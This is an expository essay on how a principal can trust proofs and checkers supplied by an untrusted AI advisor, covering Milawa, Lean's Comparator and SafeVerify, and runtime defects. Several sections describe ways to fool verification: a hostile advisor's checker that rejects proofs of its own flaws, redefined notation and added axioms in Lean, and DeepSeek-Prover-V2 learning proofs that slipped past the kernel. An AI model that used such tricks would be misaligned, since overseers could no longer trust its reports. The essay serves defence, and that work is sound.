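Checking the proof at Level 1 ran out of memory on a machine with 32 GB. From Level 2 to Level 11, the checking time fell from almost nine hours to under three minutes. Checking took slightly longer at Levels 5 and 10 than at the levels just below them, but Davis did not keep other users off the machine, so these small differences may mean little.

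A second theorem, about a rule for logical equivalence, was small enough to build at every level. Checking it took 11,440 seconds at Level 1 and 12.6 seconds at Level 11, which is about 900 times faster. How much a principal gains depends on the proof, since a level that speeds up case splitting does little for a proof that is mostly rewriting.

The complete chain has 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems and takes up 8.4 GB. Davis tried to check it on 18 combinations of computer and Lisp system to guard against faults in any one machine. Eleven finished, taking between 19 hours and 13 days. The other seven crashed or ran out of memory, but none of the 18 rejected a proof. Checking the chain on the verified runtime Jitawa took five days.

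The 19-hour run only has to be done once. Moving the sample theorem from Level 2 to Level 11 saves almost nine hours, so the run would save time overall after about three proofs of that size. The human work took much longer. Davis spent about two and a half years on the main programming and proving, which a capable advisor could take over.

### Why the advisor may write both the checker and its proof

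Davis says that users may produce their proofs with any tools, including "untrusted or extralogical ones". He sketched the fidelity argument in ACL2, whose soundness he did not rely on. He then found the proofs for every level with Milawa's own top-level prover, which had not yet been certified. To make his tools emit higher-level proofs, he redefined functions inside ACL2 in a way that made ACL2 inconsistent. This did no harm because a finished proof counted only if the current checker accepted it.

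An AI advisor can take Davis's place. It sends the principal the code of a new checker and a proof of its fidelity claim. If the code contains a hidden case that accepts an unprovable statement, the claim is false, and in a sound logic a false claim has no proof. The principal therefore does not need to read the new code. This protects the principal much better than code review, which a skilled adversary can defeat by hiding the case well.

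The arrangement works only if the principal controls what the advisor has to prove. In Milawa, the `switch` command takes only the name of the new function. The kernel constructs the fidelity claim from that name and checks that this exact formula is among the theorems it has accepted, so an advisor cannot substitute a weaker one.

The claim also mentions `logic.proofp`, so an advisor who could choose the meaning of that name could make the claim empty. Davis and Myreen's version of the kernel prevents this with a table of its own functions. If someone introduces `logic.proofp` into the logic with a definition that doesn't exactly match the kernel's, the kernel stops with an error.

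After ten switches, the principal still depends on the logic, the original checker, the code that processes the commands, and the system that runs them. These are small enough for people to inspect, but inspection can miss bugs. Davis wrote Milawa's kernel to be obviously correct, and many careful people had read it, but when he and Myreen verified it, they found two bugs. One was a harmless omission in the initial table of functions. The other let the kernel accept definitions with malformed parameter lists as axioms. They saw no way to derive a false statement from either, though the second could probably have caused undefined behaviour on an ordinary Lisp system. Both bugs appear in the printed text of Davis's dissertation.

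### Why consistency is not enough

Suppose the new checker accepts a proof of φ. The logic L can prove this by calculation, and with the fidelity claim it can then prove □φ, the statement that φ has a proof in L. In the argument for switching, the principal then concludes that φ really does have a proof in L. The consistency of L does not justify this step, because a consistent logic can prove that a proof exists when there is none.

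For example, Gödel's second theorem implies that if L is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the axiom "L is inconsistent". Call the enlarged logic L⁺. Its new axiom, which means that False has a proof in L, is false. Every proof in L is also a proof in L⁺, so L⁺ proves that False has a proof in L⁺, and therefore that every statement does.

For a checker that accepts everything, the fidelity claim is that every statement it accepts has a proof in L⁺. L⁺ proves this claim, so a kernel based on L⁺ would allow the switch to that checker. The kernel would then accept False, even though L⁺ cannot prove False and every part of the system would have worked as designed.

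The missing condition is that whenever L proves that a proof exists, one actually exists. This is a special case of Σ₁-soundness, which means that if L proves that there is an object with some property a program can test, then there is such an object. Any logic whose theorems are all true is Σ₁-sound.

Milawa meets the condition because the HOL4 proof shows that everything its logic proves is true, not just that the logic is consistent. Davis and Myreen used this to prove that the kernel's test ensures that every checker it installs is faithful to the logic. A longer chain doesn't need a stronger condition. If the Level 2 checker is faithful, any fidelity claim it accepts for Level 3 has a primitive proof and is therefore true. The same reasoning applies at every later level.

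Inferring that a statement is true because it is provable requires a further assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) formalised higher-order logic (HOL) inside itself. They needed both the soundness theorem for the inner logic and an assumption about very large infinite sets to conclude that whatever the inner copy proves is true in the outer one. A principal who has only a consistency proof for a logic should look for this stronger kind of result before letting an advisor replace the checker.

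### The definition and the program

The fidelity claim is about a function defined in the logic, but the kernel runs a compiled Lisp program. If the two behave differently, the theorem does not apply to the compiled program.

Milawa keeps a function's logical definition and its executable code consistent by creating both from the same text. When a user defines a function, the kernel adds the definition to the logic as an axiom and passes it to the Lisp system to compile. The kernel rejects definitions that would redefine a kernel function or reuse the name of a built-in operation. Davis deliberately kept this connection simple, which made Milawa slower. Its functions have no arrays, hash tables or parallel execution, and all their arithmetic uses numbers of unlimited size.

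A checker can satisfy its fidelity claim in the logic and still be useless as a program. An extreme example is a checker that accepts x exactly when the conclusion of x has a primitive proof. Its fidelity claim is trivially true, and in the logic it is the best possible checker because it accepts every provable statement. But its definition relies on the witness function, which no program can compute, so the kernel would stop with an error when it ran the new checker.

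### Sound is less than secure

The essay *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* describes a hostile genie, far more intelligent than all human scientists and engineers combined, that can speak to the world only through a filter. A proof checker is an obvious candidate for the filter. If the genie also writes the filter's next version, a fidelity proof ensures that the new version doesn't accept unprovable statements, but it doesn't rule out several other kinds of sabotage.

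The fidelity claim does not prevent a new checker from rejecting valid proofs, because it covers only the proofs the checker accepts. An advisor could write a checker that satisfies the claim and works perfectly except that it rejects every proof of a flaw in the advisor's own design. All of Milawa's levels accept the steps of the levels below, but Davis and Myreen describe this as a convenience, not a requirement. A principal can demand a second theorem, that the new checker accepts everything the old one does, or keep the old checker available.

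The fidelity claim also doesn't guarantee that the new checker ever finishes. Milawa gets that guarantee from the termination proofs it requires for recursive definitions. But a function that terminates can still take longer than anyone can wait. This is a bigger problem at the higher levels, where a proof may be little more than a list of tactics to apply, so a short message from the advisor can start a very long computation.

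The claim also doesn't cover what the program does besides returning an answer. A checker written in a general-purpose language could always return the right verdict and still delete files or send data over a network. Milawa's checkers can't do this, but only because functions defined in its logic have no access to files or to the kernel's printing command. This also prevents a new checker from printing a false announcement of a theorem. A principal who uses the same method in a richer language needs a sandbox or a separate proof about the program's effects.

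The theorem about the whole Milawa system has a similar gap, because a runtime that always stopped immediately with an error would satisfy it. Davis and Myreen ruled this out by running the system through the whole chain without an error.

### Certificates for individual answers

Instead of certifying the program that finds the answers, the principal can require a certificate with every answer and verify only the program that checks certificates. This is now common practice for SAT solvers, which decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions called clauses. If the answer is yes, the choice itself is the certificate. If the answer is no, the solver needs a proof. Take these four clauses:

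```
1.  a or b
2.  a or (not b)
3.  (not a) or c
4.  (not a) or (not c)
```

No choice of values satisfies all of them, and two further lines are enough to prove it:

```
5.  a               using 1, 2
6.  contradiction   using 5, 3, 4
```

To check line 5, the checker assumes that a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, but clause 2 forces it to be false, so a must be true. For line 6, clause 3 forces c to be true and clause 4 forces it to be false. The LRAT proof format includes the clause numbers on the right, which list the clauses to use in order, so the checker never has to search. The solver does more work to record them, but the checker becomes simpler, faster and easier to verify.

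CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* lists several verified checkers, including `cake_lpr` for SAT proofs, `cake_pb` for problems with linear constraints on true-or-false variables, and `cake_vipr` for optimisation problems that mix whole-number and fractional variables. The annual SAT competitions use `cake_lpr` and `cake_pb` to check solvers' results. The correctness proofs cover the checkers' machine code. Users still have to trust the formal definitions of the problem and the input format, the model of the machine and its operating environment, and the HOL4 theorem prover.

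Moore raises the choice between verifying a prover once and checking every proof at runtime. If each answer comes with a certificate that is checked at runtime, the solver can change every week without any new verification, but a certificate must be produced and checked for every answer. Milawa's sample theorem shows that a certificate may be impossible to build if its steps are too small. A format such as LRAT avoids this by allowing larger steps that suit the problem, much as Milawa's higher levels do.

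Nobody can write a fidelity proof for a large neural network, so an AI advisor has to supply a certificate each time for its own reasoning. The method used in Milawa does apply to conventional programs the advisor writes, including a checker for a more compact kind of certificate.

### Proof by reflection in Rocq

Rocq users can verify shortcuts without replacing the checker. A user who often proves polynomial equations can write a function that converts any polynomial to a standard form, and prove once that two polynomials with the same standard form are equal. To prove that (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y², the user then applies this theorem, and the kernel computes both standard forms and compares them. The user does not have to prove the individual algebraic steps, because the computation is part of Rocq's test for definitional equality. Davis credits Grégoire and Mahboubi with a procedure of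 this kind for Rocq.

Davis also describes a procedure that Chaieb and Nipkow verified in Isabelle for a restricted form of arithmetic. It was reportedly 200 times faster than an equivalent tactic that produced every proof step, but it needed an experimental new rule that let the system treat the output of a compiled program as proof.

In Rocq, the user proves that the two polynomials are equal, rather than that a proof of their equality exists, so the method doesn't need the extra condition that Milawa's switch places on the logic. But it only works for a class of statements whose meaning the user can define inside the logic, such as equations between polynomials. Davis points out that it can't be used to reason about provability in general, as Milawa did to replace its whole checker. It also requires a kernel that can run large computations quickly, and the principal has to trust the code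 that makes this possible.

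## Whether the proved statement is the one that was asked

A sound checker can still accept a proof of the wrong statement, because someone has to translate the principal's question into a formal statement and the checker verifies only the proof. According to The Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one.

Translation mistakes are dangerous when they make a statement easier to prove than the original. Some other mistakes are harmless. For example, Xena gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An advisor that tries to prove it will fail, and the principal will probably discover the mistake.

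### How a statement becomes too easy

A file can prove a different statement from the one asked by changing what the symbols mean. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line makes Lean read the plus sign between natural numbers as multiplication. The second states that 1 + 0 = 0, which is now true because 1 × 0 = 0. The kernel's check is correct, because Lean has already replaced the plus sign with a reference to its definition, which in this file is multiplication. The file compiles and passes lean4checker, a tool that runs compiled declarations through the kernel a second time.

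The display is misleading too. If the user asks Lean to print the theorem, it shows 1 + 0 = 0. In the same discussion, Niels Voss pointed to Pollack consistency, which is roughly the property that a formula printed by a prover keeps its meaning when someone types it back in. Rute's theorem lacks this property, since the printed formula is a false statement about addition when typed into a fresh file. This trick would be enough for Paulson's dishonest contractor, who tampers with how formulas appear on the screen.

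An author can also add an axiom, and anyone who adds the Riemann hypothesis to Lean this way can prove it in one line. Lean can list the axioms behind each theorem, and ordinary mathematics needs only three: `propext` (statements that imply each other are equal), `Quot.sound` (equivalent objects become equal when a user groups them into one) and `Classical.choice` (a form of the axiom of choice). Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation. Unfinished proofs also show up there, because Lean treats `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, as an axiom. But the command that prints the list is ordinary code, and Voss warned that a hostile file can change its behaviour.

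A theorem can also be true because nothing satisfies its hypotheses. "Every encryption key longer than 32 bytes and shorter than 16 bytes resists attack" is true, since no such key exists. In a long specification, the conflicting conditions may be thousands of lines apart, or the conflict may come from a definition. Lean functions must return a value for every input, so library authors choose a default value wherever the mathematical function is undefined. Mathlib defines the Dedekind zeta functions, which are relatives of the Riemann zeta function, as plain infinite series, with a default value of 0 wherever the series does not converge absolutely. The extended Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where these functions are zero. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, part of a collection of conjectures in Lean, omits the hypothesis because the default values would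 count as spurious zeros.

A false conjecture like this is harmless as long as people only try to prove it. But number theorists often prove results that assume the extended Riemann hypothesis, and a Lean theorem that assumed the false version would be worthless, because anything can be proved from a false assumption. The usual protection is to ask the advisor to also prove that something satisfies the hypotheses. This doesn't work when one of the hypotheses is an open conjecture.

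Finally, the specification may omit a requirement. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. In Voss's example, a homework assignment asks for a program that takes a number n and returns a prime greater than n, and a student can write one that has the required type in Lean but runs forever. The specification of lean-zip, a compression library with proofs in Lean, also lacked a requirement.

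In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, the pseudonymous author Sonny tested how many such tricks automatic checks catch. Sonny wrote seven tiny Lean files, five of which seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and one that 1 is prime. All seven build successfully. Listing the axioms exposes two of the six tricks, and running the proofs through the kernel again exposes one more. The other three pass every kernel, including a separate one written in Rust, and only a person who reads the statement and its definitions will notice them.

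### Comparator

In his 2025 post, Rute proposed an official Lean tool that would compare an untrusted proof with a reference statement written by someone else. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, has since built one called Comparator to support the AIMO competitions, in which AI systems solve olympiad problems. Its documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, explains how it works.

The principal writes a challenge file that contains the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. A settings file lists the names of the theorems to check and the axioms the proof may use. The advisor sends a solution file that states the same theorem and proves it. Comparator then works through these steps:

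| Step | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Build the challenge in a sandbox and export it as data | Little, since the principal already trusts this file; the developers call it extra paranoia |
| Build the solution in a sandbox | Code in the solution that changes the challenge, the checker or other files on the machine |
| Export the solution as data, in a stricter sandbox | Compiled files that corrupt the program that loads them |
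| Compare every declaration that the challenge's statement uses with its counterpart in the solution | Redefined notation, altered definitions, a weaker theorem or a missing one |
| Check which axioms the proof uses | Assumed results and unfinished proofs |
| Run the exported solution through Lean's kernel | Invalid proofs, including any that the build never sent to the kernel |
| Run it through nanoda, a second kernel (optional) | Proofs that exploit a bug in only one of the two kernels |

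It matters that Comparator exports the principal's statement before any of the advisor's code runs. It then compares exported definitions rather than what appears on the screen, so Rute's trick fails. The plus sign refers to addition in the challenge but to something else in the solution, and the two do not match.

The guarantee holds only if the principal controls everything the challenge file imports and has not already compiled the solution on the same machine, since that could have altered the challenge. The sandbox must also be secure. Its current version has a known vulnerability, which the recommended command works around until Linux 7.1 fixes it. Finally, the kernel must be correct, and in 2026 a kernel bug let a false proof through Comparator as well. With nanoda switched on, only one of the two kernels has to be correct, but at least one soundness bug has affected both.

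Comparator cannot detect impossible hypotheses or missing requirements in the challenge, because a solution that copies the challenge exactly will have the same defects.

Comparator also gives a weaker guarantee when the principal leaves a definition for the advisor to fill in. For example, a principal who wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true might leave a statement A open and ask for a proof that the hypothesis holds exactly when A does, hoping the advisor will fill in "true" or "false". If the advisor fills in the Riemann hypothesis itself, the proof is trivial and every check passes. Comparator's developers therefore require a further check of all such solutions, possibly by a person.

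### SafeVerify and the DeepSeek proofs

SafeVerify is an older tool with the same purpose, written by a programmer who goes by GasStationManager. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the tool takes two compiled files, the target and the submission, and runs the contents of both through the kernel. It then checks that everything in the target appears in the submission with the same name, kind and type, and that the submission uses only the three standard axioms. Websites that pay bounties for proofs use it, and PutnamBench, a benchmark of competition problems, has used it to verify some entries on its leaderboard.

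SafeVerify protects the principal less well than Comparator does. The user has to compile the submission first, which runs the advisor's code, and SafeVerify provides no sandbox for this step. SafeVerify then loads the compiled files directly. Comparator's developers avoid doing this because such files go straight into the program's memory, which a sophisticated attacker could exploit. By default, SafeVerify also doesn't recheck imported files.

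Comparator requires the principal to list open definitions by name, whereas SafeVerify lets the submission change any definition that depends on an open one, even indirectly. If the principal leaves f open and defines a test g in terms of f, the advisor can rewrite g. The documentation suggests ways to avoid this, but the principal has to know about the problem to use them.

SafeVerify is stricter in one respect. It rejects definitions marked `partial`, a keyword that allows functions that never finish, so it would catch the homework program that runs forever.

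GasStationManager wrote SafeVerify before the spring of 2025. That spring, Lean users discovered that some apparent proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, were invalid. Rute and others described the case in May 2025. The proofs looked rather empty and used `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a useful result. Because of a defect in Lean's tooling, a theorem with such a proof could go unreported as an error without ever reaching the kernel. It would then be missing from the environment of accepted declarations.

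Rute argued that lean4checker, which many people said DeepSeek should have used, would not have been enough, because it checks the theorems it finds but has no list of the theorems that should be there. SafeVerify and Comparator both look for the required theorem by name, and SafeVerify has a special version for rechecking DeepSeek's published solutions.

Until then, Lean users had believed that a theorem could avoid the kernel's check only if someone wrote special code for the purpose. The DeepSeek proofs contained only everyday tactics. Rute thought that the model had tried a very large number of things, that one of them happened to work because of a bug, and that training then reinforced it, without the model having planned anything.

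Chris Bailey, another participant, asked whether the bug had made the model worse or only distorted its reported results. GasStationManager answered that it had made the model worse, because the model now sometimes produced invalid proofs and had probably learned to use the same technique in similar situations. Bailey also thought that rechecking everything in full was too slow during training. If that is right, models will often train against a weaker check than the one a careful principal uses, and the principal should expect some of what they learn to work only against the weaker check.

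### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, which he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Nobody could vouch for the proof by reading it. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that Alpöge himself does not fully understand some of its techniques. The principal, here the whole mathematical community, had to rely on the statement and the machine checks.

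The statement is short. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which in ordinary notation reads:

```
for every complex number s:
    if    ζ(s) = 0,
          s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and
          s is not 1
    then  the real part of s is 1/2
```

The numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on are the "trivial" zeros, which the hypothesis has always excluded. The statement also excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean has to assign a value. A number theorist can check all this in a few minutes.

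The definition of ζ takes longer to check because it depends on a lot of other material in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the project that produced this material, and it appeared more than a year and a half before the proof, so Alpöge and Claude could not have shaped the definition to suit their argument. The project also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, and a seriously wrong definition would probably have caused problems in that work.

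The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. To establish that the code proves the statement, they wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a similar feature of the checker con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches the statement in that file.

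Sutherland (2026), in *RH Lean proof*, published a log of the individual checks. The 8,322 Mathlib files he used matched the official ones byte for byte, which rules out a doctored copy of the library. All 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors and passed a second run through the kernel, and the main theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. Nanoda checked the exported proof, a file of about 62 GB, in 28 minutes, and con-leche checked it in a little over three minutes. Lean4Lean also accepted every module, although five first exceeded its default computation limit.

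According to the communities, con-leche comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. Lean4Lean does not yet have a complete theorem of this kind. Con-leche and nanoda worked on an inert export that malicious code in the source files could not reach, whereas Lean4Lean read the compiled files.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool based on the same family of models that had helped find the proof. He published the commands and a hash of every file, and dozens of other people compiled the code and got the same export. This largely answers a principal who might object that the advisor was checking its own work.

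HeadTopics also reports that Sutherland tested the meaning of the statement by using the theorem to derive a different statement that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. If Mathlib's version were subtly too weak, this derivation would be a likely place for the problem to show.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, also confirmed the result with separate computer checks of both the original proof and a much shorter version. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) puts the shorter version at some 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Several kernels had already accepted the original, so another computer check of it adds only a little assurance. The short version adds more because people can realistically study 76,000 lines, and a proof that exploited a bug would have to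 contain a step that makes no mathematical sense. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Rubinstein has also published a draft explaining the methods to other mathematicians.

The name of a theorem can still mislead. News reports said that Alpöge had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland's log shows that this refers only to the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family that includes the zeta function. The proof does not cover similar conjectures about many other L-functions.

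### The OpenAI manuscripts

The mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 are less reassuring. Xena found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is impressive but isn't the conjecture. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, and Xena suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were complete.

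The 13% figure counts only papers whose main theorem is missing from the Lean translation, so it is not an error rate for translation into Lean. A main theorem that is present but slightly wrong is harder to spot, and Xena stresses that for many of the papers nobody has yet compared the Lean statement with the original. Comparator would not settle the matter, because OpenAI also wrote the challenge files, including one for the corollary in the Lech paper. A proof that matches a challenge file shows that the advisor proved the statement it chose, which may differ from the one that was asked.

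In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, as a paper with a Lean proof. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the principal has a verified answer, but the paper's explanation of it is unverified, so the principal should not rely on the paper for anything beyond the theorem itself.

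The other result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The official prize problem is to prove that the theory exists in a rigorous sense and that it has a property called a mass gap. OpenAI announced a proof of the first part. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists compared the roughly one million lines of Lean code with the problem and said they were satisfied, although they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

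*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, disputes this. It quotes the official description of the problem, which excludes "weak existence", meaning an argument that some limiting object exists without a proof that it has the required properties. According to the post, OpenAI has proved only weak existence. If this account of the theorem is right, the official wording seems clear enough to rule out the result as a solution to the first part of the prize problem. Running more checkers cannot resolve the dispute, because it is about which statement would count as an answer and does not depend on an error in the proof.

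Some statements depend on so many definitions that even reading them is a large job. Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

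According to Xena, the proof itself is by far the strongest evidence that the classification is stated correctly. If one group on the list were defined incorrectly, the real group would usually be missing. The theorem that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false, and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But the proof does not rule out extra entries that don't belong on the list, since they would leave the theorem true and make it easier to prove. The principal would therefore also need a proof that every group on the list is finite and simple.

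## When the running program departs from its mathematical model

A proof about a program is a proof about a mathematical description of that program. A compiler translates the source code, and the result depends on a runtime, libraries, an operating system and a processor. The proof extends down only as far as someone has described these layers mathematically and proved that each one implements the layer above. Everything below that point belongs to the trusted computing base.

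The proof checker is itself a program, so a fault in the layers beneath it can give the principal a wrong verdict even if the checker's rules are correct. The advice may also be a program that comes with a proof, and then the principal needs to know what the proof does not cover before running the program.

### Jitawa

Jitawa, the Lisp runtime that Davis and Myreen built for Milawa, extends the proof almost to the hardware. It reads Lisp expressions as text, compiles and runs them, reclaims unused memory and prints the results. All 8,200 lines of its x86 machine code are verified in HOL4.

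The proof starts from a description of how Lisp should behave, with no mention of processors or memory. In *A verified runtime for a verified theorem prover*, Myreen and Davis needed 400 lines of logic for this description in Jitawa's first version. Such a description can also contain mistakes, so they checked the part about reading and printing by proving that printing any expression and reading the text back gives the original expression.

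Davis and Myreen then connected Lisp values with bits. They represented a number as a tagged 32-bit word and a pair as an address in memory, and proved theorems about short pieces of machine code. For example, the three bytes 48 8B D8 make the processor copy one register to another. Under this representation, they also copy one Lisp value to another. A tool combined such pieces into longer programs, including the compiler and the parser, and proved that each program computes the intended function.

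Jitawa also writes new machine code while it runs, because it compiles every function before using it. This is risky, since the processor's instruction cache may still hold an older copy of the same memory. The HOL4 model of the processor includes this cache, so the proof has to account for outdated copies. If the model had left out the cache, Davis and Myreen could have proved a program correct that fails on a real chip.

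Milawa's logic has numbers of any size, but Jitawa can represent only numbers below 2³⁰. If a calculation exceeds this limit or memory runs out, Jitawa stops with an error message. The correctness theorem allows this at any time, so the principal may get no answer but won't get a wrong one.

The final theorem is about the text that Milawa prints. The original kernel printed only the number and name of each theorem it accepted, so Davis and Myreen added a command that prints the formula itself. They proved that every formula printed by this command is true, whatever the input.

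A small unverified program, with 200 lines of C and 200 of assembly, reserves memory and starts Jitawa. Jitawa also calls two standard C functions, `fgets` to read its input and `fputs` to write its output, and the proof assumes that both work. A fault in `fgets` might do little harm. If it delivered the wrong characters but otherwise worked correctly, Milawa would still print only true formulas, because the theorem covers every input, but they might not be the formulas the principal submitted. A faulty `fputs` could print anything, including false formulas.

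The processor model covers 49 instructions, a small part of the x86 set. The verified code uses only these, but the model has to describe them correctly. Davis and Myreen adapted the model from an older 32-bit one that had passed extensive tests against real chips, and they tested the 64-bit version less thoroughly. The model leaves out the operating system, which could in principle overwrite Jitawa's memory. It also leaves out time and power use, so the theorem does not cover what an observer might learn from them. Myreen and Davis point out that even a verified processor design would not remove all doubt, because nobody can be sure that the factory made the chip correctly or that nothing interferes with it as it runs.

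Jitawa's compiler performs almost no optimisations. On Milawa's full chain of proofs, Jitawa is about eight times slower than a leading unverified Lisp system.

### CakeML

Jitawa was built for one prover, whereas CakeML offers a similar guarantee to anyone who writes a checker with its tools. The developer defines the checker as a function in HOL4's logic and proves that it accepts only correct certificates. CakeML's translator then turns the function into source code, and its verified compiler turns the source code into machine code. Each stage has its own proof, and together they give a theorem about the bytes that the principal runs:

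```
function in the logic     accepts only correct certificates
CakeML source code        computes the same function
machine code              behaves like the source code
```

The proof also covers CakeML's large-integer library, memory management, and memory layout. The principal still has to trust the functions outside CakeML that connect the program to the operating system. The processor models also have to match real chips, although CakeML's developers have tested the models extensively.

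Verifying a compiler's output removes the need to verify the compiler itself. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the developers of seL4, a small operating system kernel with a proof of correctness, did this. They showed that the machine code compiled from their 10,000 lines of C has the same meaning as the C, so they no longer had to trust the compiler. Writing seL4 took about two person-years, and proving it correct took another 11.

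### Defects beneath Lean

Lean has no comparable proof below its source code. It compiles programs to C, and its runtime contains C++ code that no theorem covers. Several defects found in 2026 show what can go wrong there.

Ten AI agents wrote and verified the compression library lean-zip. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte with lean-zip and then decompressing the result returns the original data. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library with a Claude agent. The post's author first removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed varied inputs to another program and watch for failures, for about 19 hours. In almost 106 million runs, it found no memory errors in the code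 compiled from Lean, but found two other defects.

The more serious defect was in Lean's runtime. When a program requests an array, the runtime adds a few bytes for bookkeeping to the requested size, but it did not check whether the sum fitted in 64 bits. If the request was large enough, the sum wrapped around to a small number. The runtime then reserved a tiny block of memory, and the program could write past its end. When the post appeared, every version of Lean 4 had this defect and a fix was pending. The kernel's logic was not at fault, but the defect broke the assumption that the runtime supplies as much memory as a program requests. Jitawa has size limits too, but Davis and Myreen had to account for them to prove it correct.

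The other defect was in lean-zip's own code for opening ZIP archives. The code used the size stated in an archive's header without checking it against the actual file size, so a tiny archive with a false header could make the program run out of memory and crash. That part of lean-zip had no theorems, so neither a proof's assumptions nor, again, the kernel's logic was at fault. The theorem about compression and decompression covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, so it does not rule out a crash on a file supplied by an attacker.

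The absence of memory errors in the compiled code is impressive, but the proofs are only partly responsible for it. Claude, which did not know about the proofs, attributed the result to Lean's type system. An unverified program in another memory-safe language would probably have done well too. Fuzzers that look for crashes also miss most outputs that are merely wrong, and those are the errors lean-zip's theorem rules out.

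A mismatch between two versions of a Lean function led to an apparent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Some Lean functions have both a logical definition, which proofs refer to, and faster native code, which runs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a mismatch in a function that extracts part of a string. The security company requested a one-byte slice at an enormously high position. The result is the empty string by the logical definition, but the native code returned the whole string. Lean's `native_decide` tactic runs compiled code and accepts the result as proof, so Trail of Bits could prove that the slice was empty using ordinary evaluation and that it was not empty using `native_decide`. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's editor showed its usual check marks for the proof.

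In this case, the proof assumed that the native code matches the definition, and that assumption failed. Trail of Bits stresses that the kernel was not unsound. Each use of `native_decide` adds an axiom that represents trust in the compiler, and this axiom appeared in the theorem's list of axioms alongside the three standard ones. A principal who allows only those three would have rejected the proof.

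Trail of Bits found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to try a new method of code review. It affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory fault about three hours after the report, and they fixed the mismatch five days after the report.

A third defect was in how the runtime manages memory, and the list of axioms would not have revealed it. Lean counts the references to each object and frees its memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had only 32 bits and could overflow, which corrupted the object's state. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found this defect with the company's internal models, according to the release notes for version 4.34.0 (Lean 2026). On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the runtime free an object that the official kernel was still using, and could use this to prove False. The kernel's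 rules were correct, but they rely on expressions not changing while the kernel checks them. Lean now freezes any counter that overflows. The same release also fixed two faults in the kernel's own code.

Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected. Lean4Lean and con-leche are written in Lean and use its runtime, so proofs about their source code cannot rule out a defect of this kind. An unverified checker in another language can therefore provide protection that a verified checker in Lean does not.

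The last case concerns GMP, the C library that Lean uses for arithmetic with large numbers. According to the Lean project, versions of GMP before 6.3.0 have bugs that can lead to unsound results in rare cases. Lean's kernel relies on GMP for its fast built-in arithmetic, so it could accept a wrong result as a step in a proof. The assumption that fails here is that the library calculates correctly, and the logic is again not at fault. Since version 4.34.0, building Lean requires GMP 6.3.0 or newer, unless the builder overrides the check or uses Lean's own code for large numbers. The release notes don't mention any false proof caused by these bugs.

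### Random tests of compilers

GMP's developers blamed compilers for most of the problems people had when building the library. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) quote this remark in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, and their results support it. They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

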